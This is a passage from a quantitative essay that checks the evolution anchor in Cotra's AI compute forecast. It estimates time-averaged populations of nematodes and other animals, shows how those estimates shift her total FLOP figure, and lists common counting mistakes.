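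The base-case average would fall to a tenth of today's number only if nematode densities in both soil and the sea floor had been about 13 percent of present levels for as long as nematodes lived there. That would include the last 400 million years, when forests covered much of the land. The evidence doesn't suggest so large a difference. Making all northern and temperate soils as thinly populated as tropical ones removes only 39 percent of soil nematodes, and the shell content of limestone has risen only about fourfold since the Cambrian. But the shell record covers only shallow seas, and past plant production on land is poorly known. A long-lasting difference in food supply is therefore a larger source of uncertainty in the estimate than any extinction or late arrival.

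### If other animals matter more

Arthropods and vertebrates spread later than marine nematodes, so today's numbers are a poorer guide to their averages. The table assumes that each group had its present number for the time shown and was absent before that. The last column is the average population multiplied by the number of neurons per animal, using counts for a nematode (302), a springtail (5,800), a fruit fly (2 × 10^5), a copepod (400 to 7,300) and a zebrafish (5 × 10^6).

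| Group | Alive today | Million years at that number | Time-averaged population | Neurons, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 6.4 × 10^20 | 600 in the sea, 400 in soil | 4.9 × 10^20 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 385 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| Insects | 2 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 320 | 1.1 to 5.3 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^22 to 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Copepods | 10^20 | 300 | 5 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^22 to 3.7 × 10^23 |
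| Fish | 10^15 | 100 to 500 | 1.7 to 8.3 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^20 to 4 × 10^21 |

The average for insects is about half of today's number, and for mites and springtails it is about two-thirds. The average for fish could be as low as a sixth of today's number if fish became numerous only when the modern fish of the middle depths evolved. The date for copepods comes from their oldest undisputed remains. If copepods reached 10^20 only 100 million years ago, their average would be 1.7 × 10^19.

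A group's late arrival can lower its average population more than tenfold only if the group spread in the last 60 million years. Humans are the extreme case. Even if seven billion people had been alive throughout the last 10,000 years, the average over 600 million years would be only about 120,000. At Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, they would add about 10^20 FLOP/s to the average, which is negligible next to the nematodes' 5 × 10^24 FLOP/s. This supports her decision to leave humans out.

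### The effect on Cotra's figure

The table puts each average into Cotra's formula, with 10^16 seconds and 10^4 FLOP/s for each animal as before.

| Case | Average population | Total FLOP | Shift in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.4 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^40 | −0.85 |
| Base | 4.9 × 10^20 | 4.9 × 10^40 | −0.31 |
| Cotra | 10^21 | 10^41 | 0 |
| High | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^41 | +0.26 |

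The base case halves her total, a drop of 0.3 orders of magnitude. About 0.2 of that comes from starting with 6.4 × 10^20 nematodes today instead of 10^21, and only 0.1 from the population history. She also rounded the time down, which lowered her total by a similar factor. With the unrounded 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, the base case gives 9.4 × 10^40 FLOP, close to her original figure.

Including the other animals also offsets the reduction. The neurons in the previous table add up to between 2.3 × 10^23 and 6.6 × 10^23. At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, the rate implied by Cotra's figure for a nematode, they would perform between 8 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^41 FLOP in 10^16 seconds. Her total of 10^41 FLOP is therefore reasonable for small animals, partly because her high nematode count makes up for her leaving out insects and copepods.

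None of these changes would alter the order of Cotra's anchors. The next highest is a neural network that learns from tasks lasting about a year each. Her median for it is 10^38 FLOP, and even the low case is 140 times higher than that.

Cotra calls her 10^21 the average population of our "ancestors", but it includes nematodes, which are not ancestors of humans. Counting only the human line would give a far smaller number. The population of all animals is the right one to use because the anchor covers the computation in all animal brains. Cotra also thought that engineers could improve on evolution by using smaller populations, so even a perfect count would probably be higher than the population they would need.

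### Common mistakes

Using the number of births instead of the number of animals alive at one time causes the largest error. If the average nematode lives for a month, the base case implies about 3.5 × 10^30 births over 600 million years, near the bottom of Baum's range for all creatures. Using that number as the population in Cotra's formula gives 3.5 × 10^50 FLOP, which is too high by nearly ten orders of magnitude.

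Counting overlapping groups twice usually causes a smaller error. Rosenberg and colleagues' 10^19 soil arthropods already include the 2 × 10^18 springtails that Potapov and colleagues estimate, so adding the springtails would raise the arthropod total by 20 percent. Adding 4.4 × 10^20 soil nematodes to the 10^21 that Bar-On and colleagues give for nematodes everywhere would make the total 44 percent too high. Sea-floor meiofauna include some copepods, so a sum should not count them again among marine arthropods.

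Published margins of error can make an average look far more certain than it is. If the 15 percent margin on the soil map were the only uncertainty, the base-case average would lie between 4.5 × 10^20 and 5.4 × 10^20, but the low and high cases are 1.4 × 10^20 and 1.8 × 10^21. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that their data may have biases beyond the range they calculated from random errors.

Using a species diversity curve for N(t) can give the wrong average population. These curves are a tempting substitute because palaeontologists have good ones for marine animals but no record of how the number of worms changed. Suppose the number of species rose steadily from zero to today's level over 600 million years, while the number of individuals stayed constant. The species curve would give an average of half of today's population, when the true average was equal to today's population.
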